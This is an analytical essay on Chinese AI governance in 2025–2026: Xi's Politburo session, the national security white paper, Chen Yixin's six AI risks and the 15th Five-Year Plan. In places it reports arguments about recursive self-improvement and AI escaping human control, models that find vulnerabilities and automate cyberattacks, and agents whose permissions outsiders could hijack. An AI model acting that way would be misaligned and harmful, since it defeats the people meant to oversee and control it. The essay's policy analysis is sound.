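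ChinaTalk's analyst argued that Party officials choose lecturers to present what Xi already expects to hear. On this view Zheng suited the government's priorities, because computer vision supports state surveillance, robotics supports the upgrading of factories, and he had spent decades training engineers. The analyst also noted that Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and said that technology had caused disasters for humanity in the past. Since Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, had co-written a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the analyst concluded that Xi's chosen experts resembled Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two Western pioneers of AI who warn of catastrophe. This read too much into the evidence then available on Zheng, whose remarks were ones many engineers would make about any powerful technology.

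Three months later, on 26 July 2025, he was much more specific in a keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the country's main AI event. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), he devoted one slide to safety and governance. He argued that AI was already showing some capacity to improve itself, and that once it took charge of its own training, it would develop faster and could exceed people's ability to predict or control it. He added that companies and countries that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage, but would probably weaken human oversight and make the systems harder to explain.

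This is one of the best-known forms of the loss-of-control argument, usually called recursive self-improvement. In this scenario, each generation of AI helps build a better one, until the process moves too quickly for people to check. Concordia AI noted that Zheng had not previously spoken publicly about frontier AI safety.

The speech weakens Toner's inference. A computer vision specialist can evidently worry about self-improving AI, and since he presented the argument in July, he had quite possibly thought about it by April. But nothing on record shows that he raised it with the Politburo. He may have developed his view between April and July, and even in Shanghai it was only a small part of a talk about where the technology was heading.

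The Chinese press did not always report Zheng's warning either. *WAIC2025*, Song and Chen's (2025) report for a Chinese electronics trade paper, described the four stages into which Zheng divided the history of AI, ending with machines that pursue goals people set for them and achieve general intelligence. It left out his warning, although it covered Hinton's warning that such systems might escape control. A reader who knew the speech only from this report would have taken Zheng for an optimist. The summary of the April lecture contains none of its content, so judging the lecture from it calls for similar caution.

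### What specialists made of the session

Singer made the strongest claim in the DigiChina forum. He called the "unprecedented risks" passage Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date and expected regulatory action to follow soon. His description of the passage holds up reasonably well. Xi spoke more emphatically than he had in 2018 and asked for particular mechanisms, but he was no more specific about the dangers. The initiative he introduced in October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control, and the April readout has nothing as explicit as that. Singer also wrote that the leadership recognised risks from "powerful AI models", but the text does not mention models.

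Toner based her case on the terms missing from the readout, which does not mention generative AI, language models, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. The closest it comes is a reference to the rapid evolution of "new-generation" AI, a label that was already official in 2017. She is right about the omission, and it is more telling because the drafters had approved terms available. The Politburo had mentioned general AI in 2023, and the Central Committee had named generative AI in 2024.

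The drafters may have omitted these technologies because they considered them unimportant, or because they wanted an instruction wide enough to cover every ministry and every kind of AI, including language models. Xi's visit to the Shanghai incubator makes the first explanation hard to accept. Toner herself acknowledged that Chinese officials were clearly aware of recent developments, given how much work was under way on standards for generative AI. She found little new in the Politburo's thinking about AI's challenges, but she gave too little weight to the three-part formula, which had no counterpart in 2018.

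Wagner and Zhou argued that Xi amplified China's existing policy on AI safety without redirecting it, which is the reading that best fits the wording. They accepted that "unprecedented" and the three-part formula were new, but pointed out that Xi had named no risks and described no scenario. Some standards bodies and national security experts had begun to write about dangers far more extreme than those the existing regulations covered. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that frontier risks had been on the session's agenda, and the text does not settle whether they were.

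Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute did not see safety as the main theme. Loke argued that China thought it could win its competition with the United States by putting AI to use across the economy instead of racing towards AGI. The official headline supports her on adoption, because it calls for an orientation towards applications and contains nothing about risk. ChinaTalk's analyst noted that application was far more prominent than comparable phrases were in 2018. The readout is weaker support for Loke's point about AGI, since Xi did not mention AGI even to reject it. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, another contributor, thought that Beijing would tolerate AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safeguards.

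Triolo emphasised self-reliance. He read the passage on chips and software as a direct response to American policies meant to isolate China from AI development elsewhere, and to the danger of falling behind, which he thought China's leaders probably saw as an existential threat. The space Xi gives to core technology supports Triolo's emphasis. The readout does not mention the United States or its export controls, so Triolo drew the link to American policy from his knowledge of the context. It is a safe inference, because Washington was restricting high-end chips.

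These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the specialists compared the readout with different things. Singer compared the risk paragraph with Xi's earlier statements on risk and saw an increase. Toner compared it with seven years of technical change and saw very little movement. Loke and Triolo compared it with the other paragraphs, which heavily outnumber it. The one real disagreement was over what regulators would do next. Singer and Geopolitechs expected prompt action, and Geopolitechs forecast tighter regulation and more rules in the coming years. Wagner and Zhou were unsure that regulators would move any faster.

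Past sessions are a poor basis for settling that disagreement, because what followed them varied so much in timing and kind. ChinaTalk's analyst gives two examples. The Politburo studied blockchain in 2019, and the industry ministry quoted the session in guidance it issued in 2021. It studied military governance in July 2023, and by December nine generals had lost their posts. The analyst was sceptical about AI in particular. The supervision system that the Third Plenum had called for had so far produced nothing of substance apart from the association launched in Paris, which the analyst regarded as mostly a forum for talking to foreigners.

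A published readout shows what the leadership wants officials to repeat, but it is poor evidence of what the leaders know or fear. Xinhua covered Zheng's lecture and his policy suggestions in one sentence and the members' discussion in half of another. Nobody outside the room can tell from this whether he explained language models, whether anyone asked about loss of control, or whether the three-part formula came from him, from Xi or from the staff who prepared the speech. Toner thought the leaders did not want to put the newer subjects at the centre, at least for outsiders and perhaps in their own thinking too, but readers cannot tell from the readout whether that reluctance was only for outsiders.

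Xi spoke more openly when he opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, and this time Xinhua published the full text. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. The second of his four main points was stronger awareness of risk. Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) reports that he repeated the call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must stay under human control. Singer's description of the April 2025 remarks as Xi's most direct on the subject was therefore out of date within fifteen months, although Xi asked for the same mechanisms both times.

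## AI in the 2025 national security white paper

On 12 May 2025, seventeen days after the Politburo's session on AI, the State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's National Security in the New Era*. It lists AI as a separate field of national security, alongside food, nuclear materials and the deep sea. The list is part of the holistic national security concept, the doctrine that also opens the Third Plenum's chapter on AI supervision. The doctrine matters for AI because it sets officials' priorities among dangers.

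### The holistic national security concept

Xi introduced the concept on 15 April 2014, at the first full meeting of the Central National Security Commission, the Party body that directs security policy. He named eleven fields. The white paper, whose full Chinese text appears in Erickson's *New White Paper* (2025), lists twenty: politics, the military, territory, the economy, finance, culture, society, science and technology, networks, food, ecology, resources, nuclear matters, overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology, AI and data. It says the list changes as society develops. It also denies stretching the idea of security too far, which is hard to reconcile with an open-ended list.

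AI gradually joined the list of national security domains. In May 2023 the commission called for better governance of the security of online data and AI, and a year later the Third Plenum put AI supervision in its national security chapter. In a December 2024 essay, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank close to the security authorities, called AI the newest and most prominent domain of national security. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the essay counts developing more slowly than other countries among AI's risks, along with deepfakes and cyberattacks.

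The twenty fields do not have equal rank. In the official formula, the people's security is the purpose of the national security effort, political security is its foundation and the national interest is its criterion. The white paper treats Party, people and country as one community, and so rules out any conflict between the people's security and political security, which centres on the Party's rule.

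The white paper also tells officials to plan for the other nineteen fields from the standpoint of political security, and to stop non-political risks from turning into political ones. Under this doctrine, if an AI system used in hospitals gave dangerous advice, officials would have to fix the system and also keep public anger from becoming a protest against the government. They could suppress the news to prevent a protest, but that would make the system harder to fix.

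Under the doctrine, officials should guard against every risk but concentrate on those that could delay or interrupt "national rejuvenation", the Party's term for China's return to wealth and power. Both an AI catastrophe and losing the technological competition with the United States would qualify, but the two risks require different policies.

### Public safety in February, state security in April

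On 28 February 2025 the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China. According to Concordia AI, Xi placed AI risks under public safety, together with disasters, workplace accidents, food, drugs and cybersecurity. Concordia AI writes "public security", but the Chinese word is again *anquan*. This grouping is nearly the same as the Third Plenum's, so the leadership had evidently kept to it. Three days earlier the government had released a revised national emergency plan that includes AI among the risks to monitor.

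Xi asked for preventive governance in all these areas. Like the Third Plenum's list, his request leaves open whether AI supervision should be broad or focused on frontier models.

In January, Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who heads the Party's science and technology commission, had used another term from Chinese risk management. He told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked international competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a highly probable but neglected danger. Concordia AI notes that top officials rarely apply this label to a specific risk, and that when they have used it in finance, the government has also taken concrete action. However, Ding was warning about rivalry between states. He also criticised the prospect of AI becoming a "game for the rich".

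Chen Yixin discussed that rivalry in his *Qiushi* essay of 15 April, the eleventh anniversary of Xi's 2014 speech. Chen heads the Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign intelligence, counter-intelligence and political security, and most of the essay concerns subjects such as terrorism, espionage and Taiwan. According to the summary in *AI Safety in China #20*, the paragraph on technology calls AI's development "explosive" and accuses advanced countries of maliciously blocking those trying to catch up. Chen added that new technologies could reshape civilisation, the global balance of power and the way societies govern themselves.

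Within seven weeks, two senior figures had described AI as different kinds of problem. In his February session, Xi treated it as a hazard to the public, like contaminated food, while Chen's essay treated it mainly as a contest with foreign powers, although he too wanted better risk assessment. Both are *anquan* problems, and the white paper includes both.

### The passages on AI

White papers explain policy and impose no duties. Hope (2025), in *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*, warns that they may not be authoritative policy documents and may serve particular messaging purposes. The State Council Information Office had published 173 white papers since 1991, but the 2025 paper was the first on national security as such. The office issued a short English abstract instead of a full translation, and the abstract does not mention AI.

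The term for AI (人工智能) occurs ten times, in six places, in the Chinese text, which has more than 20,000 characters. By comparison, Hope counted over 70 uses of 稳, the character for stability.

| Chapter and section | What the drafters wrote about AI | AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| I (1), the world at a crossroads | AI, quantum technology and biotechnology extend human abilities but bring risks that are hard to foresee | Threat and opportunity |
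| II (1), the holistic concept | AI is nineteenth among the twenty fields | Field to protect |
| III (3), high-quality development | China should plan ahead in AI and quantum information while it overcomes technological choke points | Industry exposed to foreign containment |
| III (5), emerging fields | China will build an AI safety supervision and assessment system | Object of regulation |
| IV (1), development and security | China is speeding up legislation on AI, biotechnology and self-driving vehicles | Object of regulation |
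| V (2), the Global Security Initiative | China wants an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI development | Subject of diplomacy |

The table does not include the use of AI in security work. Chapter VI directs officials to apply new technologies to national security, and they would certainly count AI among these, but the chapter does not mention it by name.

The white paper refers to foreign containment mostly indirectly. Its "choke points" are technologies that other countries can withhold, such as advanced chips. Chapter V rejects "walls" and "decoupling" in AI without naming the United States, though chapter IV criticises American tariffs by name. Four of the paper's ten mentions of AI are in this chapter V passage on diplomacy, which also covers Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a United Nations resolution and a group of countries that help one another build AI capacity.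 The passage ends with China's ban on exporting civilian drones for military purposes, which is the closest the paper comes to discussing AI in war.

The sentence on supervision is the most important for regulators. The Third Plenum had called for a supervision system, and the white paper added 评估 (assessment or evaluation). This could refer to testing models, which no earlier text at this level had mentioned in connection with AI. It could also mean the self-assessments that companies already filed with the CAC. The rest of the sentence describes a protective system combining people, technology, equipment and management, which would suit data-centre security better than testing what a model can do.

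The white paper discusses AI in the same paragraph as networks and data, and covers biosafety and nuclear safety in separate paragraphs. In item 51 of the Third Plenum Decision, and again in February, AI had appeared alongside food, drugs and disasters. An official who started from the white paper would therefore be more inclined to extend cybersecurity regulation to AI than to copy the controls on dangerous pathogens.

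The same paragraph shows what the Party considers a mature regime. For data, China has a law and six mechanisms: graded protection, monitoring and early warning, emergency response, security review, export controls, and countermeasures against other states. The first four could easily apply to AI models. The last two concern foreign trade and retaliation, so copying all six would give AI supervisors a second job that has little to do with model safety.

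The white paper promises "graded" management of emerging fields in general but gives no criterion for the grading. Regulators could sort models by capability, which could lead to oversight focused on frontier models, or they could sort services by industry or number of users.

The white paper does not apply Xi's April formula of monitoring, early warning and emergency response to AI specifically. It uses similar language for the security of science and technology, for data and for national security as a whole, and says that a monitoring network covering all fields is taking shape. AI is one of those fields, so the network covers it in principle. The formula is probably missing because a document this long must have been nearly complete when Xi spoke.

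The white paper promised more on AI legislation than the NPC Standing Committee had, though a white paper cannot add a bill to the legislature's agenda. According to Concordia AI, the committee committed in March 2025 only to stronger "legislative research" on AI that year.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026, Chen published a much fuller account in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) called it a rare official article. Chen's opening paragraph, which the Chinese business news outlet Caixin reprinted, describes AI as a main arena of technological competition and a new track in the strategic contest between great powers. In that paragraph, Chen quotes Xi on improving AI supervision and keeping the initiative in development and governance. Xi had said this in the opening paragraph of his April 2025 remarks,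 before he discussed risks.

Chen then lists six risks in a passage reprinted by JRJ, a Chinese finance site. The table pairs each risk with the closest topic in the white paper.

| Chen's risk, 2026 | His main concern | Closest matter in the white paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours | Defence of ideology and a clean internet, without mention of AI |
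| Cyberattack | Models find software flaws in bulk and automate attacks | Protection of critical infrastructure, without mention of AI-run attacks |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies mine data, and Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign AI products | Data security and counter-espionage law |
| Technological monopoly | Certain countries restrict access through entity lists, standards and closed systems | Choke points, export controls and a "technology war" |
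| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility and outdated laws | Emerging technologies that outpace governance |
| Warfare | AI assists with intelligence, targeting and command decisions | Military preparation in new fields, without mention of AI |

Little in the right-hand column contradicts Chen. The white paper already included most of his concerns but seldom connected them with AI. It described AI's risks as hard to foresee, much like 中国网信网's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), where the English is "unpredictable risks". Sixteen months later, Chen put the number of people using AI products in China at more than 500 million in June 2026, and cited the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as a case where AI had moved from a supporting role to a key one.

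Chen's paragraph on cyberattacks departs furthest from the white paper. He says two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a new stage in which AI fights AI. He argues that some countries and organisations can now find vulnerabilities quickly, combine them into a route of attack and complete complex hacking tasks. Frontier-focused oversight addresses this kind of concern about what the most capable models can do, and none of the early 2025 security texts had described one so concretely.

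Chen also criticises an open-source AI agent nicknamed "lobster" that became popular in China in the first half of 2026. An agent carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and he warns that outsiders could take remote control of the permissions it holds on a device. Chen classifies this as a risk of espionage and leaks, although the flaw is in the software itself, regardless of what a foreign government intends.

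*中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao, lists the remedies as Party leadership, an AI safety supervision platform, better early warning, legislation, international cooperation, and more research on chips and software frameworks. *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, also reports the platform and a plan to give companies and government departments regular guidance on preventing risks. Neither report names an operator or legal basis for the platform, or mentions a power to stop a model's release. The word 平台 (platform) suggests a technical system for gathering information, which would fit the monitoring part of Xi's formula.

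### What the security frame brings

The best argument for treating AI as a national security matter is that it brings the subject to officials who can act. The Central National Security Commission can order a ministry to share information about an incident, while TC260 can recommend a standard but cannot give such an order. In the white paper, the government promises more money and staff for monitoring and early warning, along with inspections and accountability for security work. Chen's choice to publish in the CAC's magazine suggests that the security ministry wants a role in supervising AI alongside the existing regulator.

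Some security specialists also take technical safety seriously. The CICIR essay predicted that AI safety would be a key area of work for five years because the Third Plenum Decision included it. It recommended keeping AI from people who would misuse it for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and making models easier to interpret. Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, went further in a February 2025 essay for a journal run by the *People's Daily*. As *AI Safety in China #20* reports, he argued that existential risk from AI belongs on the national security agenda. He proposed an institution to coordinate government, industry and researchers, and mentioned the US AI Safety Institute as a possible model.

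Agencies tend to find the dangers they exist to fight, and five of Chen's six risks involve an opponent, whether a spy, a hostile propagandist or a foreign army. The exception is the risk to social governance. Political security comes first, as the doctrine requires. The fourth risk, technological monopoly, is the danger of being denied AI systems, not of being harmed by them. Its remedy is to build Chinese chips and models faster, and officials who pursue that goal may be reluctant to delay a domestic model for safety tests.

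Companies respond to such priorities. Alibaba's safety report of April 2025, also summarised by *AI Safety in China #20*, describes libraries of approved answers, filters on user prompts and model replies, and extensive pre-release testing in which its own staff try to make models misbehave. Concordia AI found that most of this work served compliance with Chinese regulations and standards, and that the report did not discuss catastrophic risks. Those rules predate the white paper, so its treatment of AI as a security issue did not cause this focus on compliance, but more pressure from agencies concerned with political content would probably reinforce it.

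Cyberattack is the exception, because a model that can find vulnerabilities in large numbers is dangerous regardless of who trained it. Chen's warning could justify requiring Chinese developers to test their own models for this ability. But he presents it as a foreign threat to Chinese infrastructure, and the remedies that Zaobao and HK01 report do not include such testing. So far, the national security framing has mainly broadened AI oversight by adding espionage, warfare and supply chains to what officials count as AI risk.

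### How much room loss of control gets

The white paper does not mention loss of control, though the subject would have fit naturally in two places. The section on emerging fields is titled "Ensuring safety and reliability", although the standard formula for AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". The chapter does use "controllable", but to describe a domestic supply system that foreigners cannot cut off. The white paper also cites Xi's 2023 initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control, but its summary of the initiative's principles omits this and lists putting people first, using AI for good and sharing the benefits.

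None of Chen's six risks is loss of control either. He writes about fully automated cyberattacks launched by people or states, and he worries about who controls an agent's permissions, with a human intruder in mind. The CICIR essay pays much attention to catastrophes but does not explicitly discuss a model that escapes its operators. Lu's essay, the least authoritative of the security writings from this period, comes closest to discussing loss of control.

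The omission of uncontrollable AI more likely reflects the Ministry of State Security's role than doctrine or a political taboo. The ministry hunts for enemies, and a model that goes wrong on its own has no foreign sponsor for it to investigate. The doctrine has room for the subject, because an AI system that nobody could stop would plainly threaten to interrupt national rejuvenation, and the white paper's reference to risks that are hard to foresee is wide enough to cover it. The leadership had not made the subject taboo either, since Xi had publicly insisted on human control eight weeks before Chen's article appeared.

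Officials at the CAC may see it differently. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five AI risks at a press conference. The news site Jiemian (界面) tagged its report, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), with 失控 (loss of control), along with agents, permissions and boundaries. The tag is slight evidence of how much weight she gave loss of control, but the list that the security minister published twelve days later has no equivalent.

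## The Fourth Plenum recommendations and the 15th Five-Year Plan

At the Fourth Plenum on 23 October 2025, five months after the white paper, the Central Committee adopted its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan. Xinhua released the full text, *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), on 28 October, and the legislature approved the resulting Plan the following March. Both documents treat AI chiefly as a means of economic development and place its governance next to data markets and platform companies.

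### AI in the Recommendations

Only three of the sixty-one numbered items mention AI, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*. Nearly all the substance is in Item 14, on "Digital China", in the chapter on scientific self-reliance. It calls for breakthroughs in AI's basic theory and core technologies, and for a secure supply of computing power, algorithms and data. It also calls for full implementation of the "AI+" action, which means using AI to change how scientists work and combining it with industry, culture, public welfare and social governance. China is to "seize the commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications.

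Item 14 addresses governance in one sentence near its end, before a passage on platform companies. The Party pledges to strengthen AI governance and improve the relevant laws and regulations, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines.

Item 24 adds AI to the areas for cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative. Item 50, in the national security chapter, lists AI among ten emerging fields in which China must build up its security capacity. The others are networks, data, biology, ecology, nuclear matters, space, the deep sea, the polar regions and low-altitude airspace. "Capacity" here could mean protecting AI systems from attack, protecting people from AI, or having AI as good as a rival's.

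Three more items relate to AI without naming it. Item 8 promotes "embodied intelligence" (AI-guided robots and other physical machines) and calls for new approaches to regulation. Item 37 calls on officials to deal with new technology's effects on employment. Item 53 calls for unmanned combat forces and an "intelligent" military system.

Item 51 of the Recommendations covers public safety, including emergency command, workplace accidents, food and drugs, but does not mention AI. The Third Plenum Decision had placed its AI supervision clause among these subjects, and Sheehan relied on that placement to argue that the drafters had large-scale dangers in mind. Fifteen months later, the Central Committee instead listed AI with strategic fields such as space and the deep sea. The earlier instruction still runs until 2029, but the Recommendations add no support for Sheehan's reading.

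The science minister, Yin Hejun, presented the sentence on AI governance to the press on 24 October, before the full text was published. MLex's *China outlines plan to tighten AI governance, boost core technologies breakthroughs* (2025) reports that he presented it alongside basic research and core technologies. His ministry had not signed either of China's first two regulations on algorithms, so his role at the briefing is weak evidence of who would write the next ones.

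### Where the wording came from

The governance sentence repeats part of what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025, listing the same four instruments in the same order. The Recommendations omit his calls for speed and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as well as his aim of keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable. Lack of space probably explains the cuts, since the document also had to cover pensions, fishing bans and Taiwan. Even so, an official who read only the Recommendations would not learn that Xi wanted an emergency response system for AI.

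The passage on applying AI comes from the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, which set out six areas for using AI: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. Such opinions instruct ministries and local governments but do not directly bind companies.

The opinions also contain a safety passage that is more specific than anything in the Recommendations. It lists three sources of risk: "black box" models whose workings nobody can explain, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and algorithmic discrimination. In this passage, the State Council asks for assessment in advance, favours managing AI by category and grade, and repeats Xi's three-part formula. Elsewhere in the opinions, it asks for better rules on security assessment and filing.

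All three risks can occur as easily in a modest AI system used in a hospital or for recruitment as in the most capable model, so the safety passage mainly supports broader oversight. It also shows that Xi's formula moved from a Politburo readout into a State Council instruction within four months. Its absence from the October text therefore looks more like the result of shortening than a change in policy.

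### The Plan, clause by clause

The Plan is many times longer than the Recommendations and uses the Chinese term for AI about fifty times. The table compares the two documents on the points that matter most for oversight.

| Subject | Recommendations, October 2025 | Plan, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, policies, application norms and ethics | Improve all four | Improve all four |
| Algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment | Not mentioned | Strengthen these systems |
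| Risk management over an AI system's whole life | Not mentioned | Promote the establishment of a system |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Not mentioned for AI | Strengthen a risk-control system covering all three |
| Ownership of AI output and responsibility for AI | Not mentioned | Explore rules |
| General AI | Not mentioned | Explore pathways to its development |
| Evaluation of model capabilities | Not mentioned | Establish and improve a system |
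| Employment | Address the effects of new technology | Survey and respond to the effects of AI |
| AI in the national security chapters | One of ten emerging fields | Not named |

Most of the governance clauses are in chapter 14, the last chapter in the Plan's part on digital development. The chapter uses verbs of different strength. For algorithm registration and security assessment, the verb is 健全 (strengthen or make complete), which normally implies that something already exists. Registration still depends on an algorithm's power to sway public opinion, and the Plan does not add capability as a second trigger. A regulator could carry out this clause fully by running the existing registry better.

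Risk management over the whole life of an AI system could bring greater change. Chinese oversight of generative AI has concentrated on services that reach the public, whereas a life-cycle system could also cover training, testing and the developer's internal use. A very capable model can cause harm at any of these stages, for instance by attacking a computer network during a test. But the Plan does not define the stages or specify what developers must do at each one. Officials also need only "promote the establishment" (推动建立) of such a system, which they could claim to have done by commissioning a study.

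The three-part formula returns with one word changed, so that Xi's ambiguous 技术监测 (technology or technical monitoring) becomes 安全监测 (safety or security monitoring). AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) observes that the language closely mirrors Xi's, which is true of the formula as a whole. The new term makes clear that monitors should look for safety or security problems, but it fits an agency that tracks what new models can do less well. It more naturally describes monitoring deployed systems for faults, attacks and forbidden content.

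The verb also changed, from Xi's "build" (构建) a system to "improve" (健全), which the Plan also uses for the registry. The change may reflect a view that China had the beginnings of a system by March 2026. This is weak evidence, however, because 健全 is one of the most common verbs in the document and is applied to almost anything that needs work.

Chapter 14 also calls for graded management of how technology is applied. The white paper had promised grading for emerging fields but gave no criterion. If regulators follow the Plan's wording, they will sort AI by use, so that a diagnostic tool faces stricter rules than a shopping assistant even when both run on the same model. That would make oversight broader and finer-grained, but it would not single out frontier models. The clause on responsibility also covers AI in general, calling for rules that divide rights and duties among developers, operators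 and users.

The only specific harms the chapter names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, which the state will "crack down on" according to law. The list ends with 等 ("and so on"), so it is not exhaustive, and it may not be about AI alone because it follows a sentence about platform companies. All three are forms of misconduct by people or firms, and none requires a frontier model. AI Safety in China calls them a narrow subset of the risks but thinks it sensible for a five-year document to emphasise general institutions over particular dangers.

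That defence would be more convincing if the Plan were equally general elsewhere. Its chapter on the environment lists four kinds of "new pollutant" for joint control: persistent organic pollutants, endocrine disruptors, antibiotics and microplastics. A similar half-sentence about AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons would not have made the Plan obsolete by 2030. The drafters may have thought these dangers too speculative, or the ministries may not have agreed on a list.

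### General AI and capability evaluation

Chapter 12, on computing power, algorithms and data, includes an instruction to explore pathways to 通用人工智能. The term can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or "general AI", and does not necessarily suggest a machine that matches people at everything. According to AI Safety in China, it had not appeared in a major national policy document since its brief mention at a Politburo meeting in 2023. The newsletter notes that "exploring pathways" commits the government to no date or particular technique. The same sentence of the Plan encourages work on agents, robots, swarms and models that handle several kinds of data. The next sentence calls for general-purpose and industry-specific models to be developed in parallel.

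The section ends with a call for a system to evaluate model capabilities. Oversight of frontier models would need such a system, since a regulator cannot attach duties to a dangerous ability without first measuring it. But the clause appears under a heading about innovation, two chapters away from the rules on risk, and no test result triggers a duty under the Plan. The clause's purpose was most likely to find out how good Chinese models were. Officials who build the system could later add tests of whether models can help with weapons or hacking, with less work than starting from nothing.

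Safety research also gets a modest place. AI comes first in a list of eight frontier science programmes, and its entry covers high-performance chips, new model architectures, interpretable algorithms and safety technology. Interpretable algorithms let people see why a system reached its answer. This work could help with both ordinary and frontier systems, and unlike most of chapter 14, it can be carried out just by having a research ministry fund it.

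### Jobs get the clearest mechanism

The Plan is specific about how to respond to AI's effects on employment. The Recommendations had referred only to new technology, but the Plan names AI and promises a mechanism to survey its effects on employment and respond to them, with measures to keep people in their jobs, retrain them and help them find new work. A separate clause calls for officials to help AI create more jobs, so the government is counting on job gains as well as preparing for losses.

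The employment chapter also calls for monitoring and early warning. Officials are to track job losses, warn of risks and prevent large-scale unemployment. The Plan aims to keep the surveyed urban unemployment rate below 5.5%, which gives them a figure to monitor. No comparable figure exists for AI accidents. AI Safety in China reports that the government announced early in 2026 that it was preparing a dedicated policy document on AI and employment.

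This oversight covers AI's effects on society, regardless of the model involved. It extends the concern for workers in the rules on recommendation algorithms and is clearly broad in scope.

### A tool of security more than a danger

The Plan's national security chapter refers to "emerging fields" but drops the list that had included AI. The public safety chapter promises strict supervision of biotechnology research, better food and drug inspection and stronger emergency management, but it doesn't mention AI either. Chapter 52 comes closest to covering AI, promising cybersecurity protection for new technologies and applications.

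AI does appear repeatedly as a security tool. Officials are to use it in workplace safety, disaster relief, public order and cyberspace management. They are also to explore a system in which people, "digital humans" and intelligent robots work together on security. The wording is more cautious about state offices, where the deployment of large models must be "safe, prudent and orderly".

The choice of chapter probably affects which officials feel responsible. An emergency management official who looks up the section on emergencies will find instructions on floods and fires but none on AI, and may leave the AI formula to the internet regulator. According to AI Safety in China, Miao Wei, a former industry minister who sits on the standing committee of China's top political advisory body, used the *People's Daily* to propose a wider emergency mechanism for AI, with several departments involved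 and regular drills.

### What changed from the 14th Plan

AI Safety in China notes that the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, contained a brief call to speed up innovation in AI safety technology, although the article's headline says AI safety has entered a five-year plan for the first time. The new element is a set of institutions for managing risk.

The Chinese government's 14th Five-Year Plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the 15th focuses on putting it to productive use. The shift is visible in the chapter headings of each Plan's digital part. The 14th Plan had chapters on the economy, society, government and a "good digital ecosystem". The 15th keeps the final chapter on the ecosystem, but starts with inputs (computing power, algorithms and data) and then turns to applying them everywhere.

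Some of the added governance text only reflects regulation introduced since the previous plan. The legislature adopted the 14th Plan in March 2021, before China had an algorithm registry or any rules on generative AI. By 2026 the drafters had five years of regulation to summarise, so a longer passage was almost inevitable. The commitments on life-cycle risk management, emergency response and AI's effects on employment are better evidence of a change in priorities, because they go beyond what the CAC was already doing.

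### The annual reports of March 2026

Premier Li Qiang delivered the government work report at the opening of the legislature's annual session on 5 March 2026. Reviewing the previous year, he put AI first among the technologies in which China's research and application led the world. His AI agenda was mostly about adoption, including faster use of agents and support for open-source developers. According to AI Safety in China, he also called for "improving AI governance", the first such language in any government work report. The 2024 report mentioned only innovation and the AI+ initiative, and the 2025 report added large models, AI-enabled phones and robots.

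In its report, submitted the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, called for progress on AI legislation and faster construction of a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. A year earlier, it had asked only for safety and ethics to be integrated into research and applications. These annual reports matter because each has to account for what ministries did since the last one. The NDRC oversees computing infrastructure and data policy, but the CAC does not take orders from it. The legislature promised only further research on AI law in its report, so ministries would have to build the framework without a new statute for the time being.

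People at the session spoke more plainly about AI's dangers than the Plan does. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, said that AI must be "used by, serve, and remain under the control of people". Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin and a delegate to the advisory body, warned that AI with superhuman abilities and wide permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the rival company 360, warned of "hacker agents". Both men wanted more AI in cyber defence, which their companies sell. Delegates' proposals are not binding, but they show that loss of control was an acceptable subject at the meeting that approved the Plan, even though the Plan does not mention it.

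### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi himself raised the issue of human control four months later, in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He also repeated his three-part formula, so he still backed it after the Plan was adopted, even though the Recommendations had omitted it.

The Shanghai speech went further on the danger than either planning document, possibly because it had a different audience. Much of the speech was addressed to other governments, as was Xi's initiative of October 2023, which also insisted on human control. The Recommendations and the Plan instruct Chinese officials, and "keep AI under human control" is hard to turn into a task for a provincial bureau. A less generous explanation is that the leadership finds the principle useful in diplomacy but has not decided what it should require at home.

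TC260's Governance Framework 3.0 cites "four questions of the era", a phrase that would fit the questions Xi asked in his Shanghai speech. It has not been confirmed that the committee took them from that speech.

### What a five-year plan can compel

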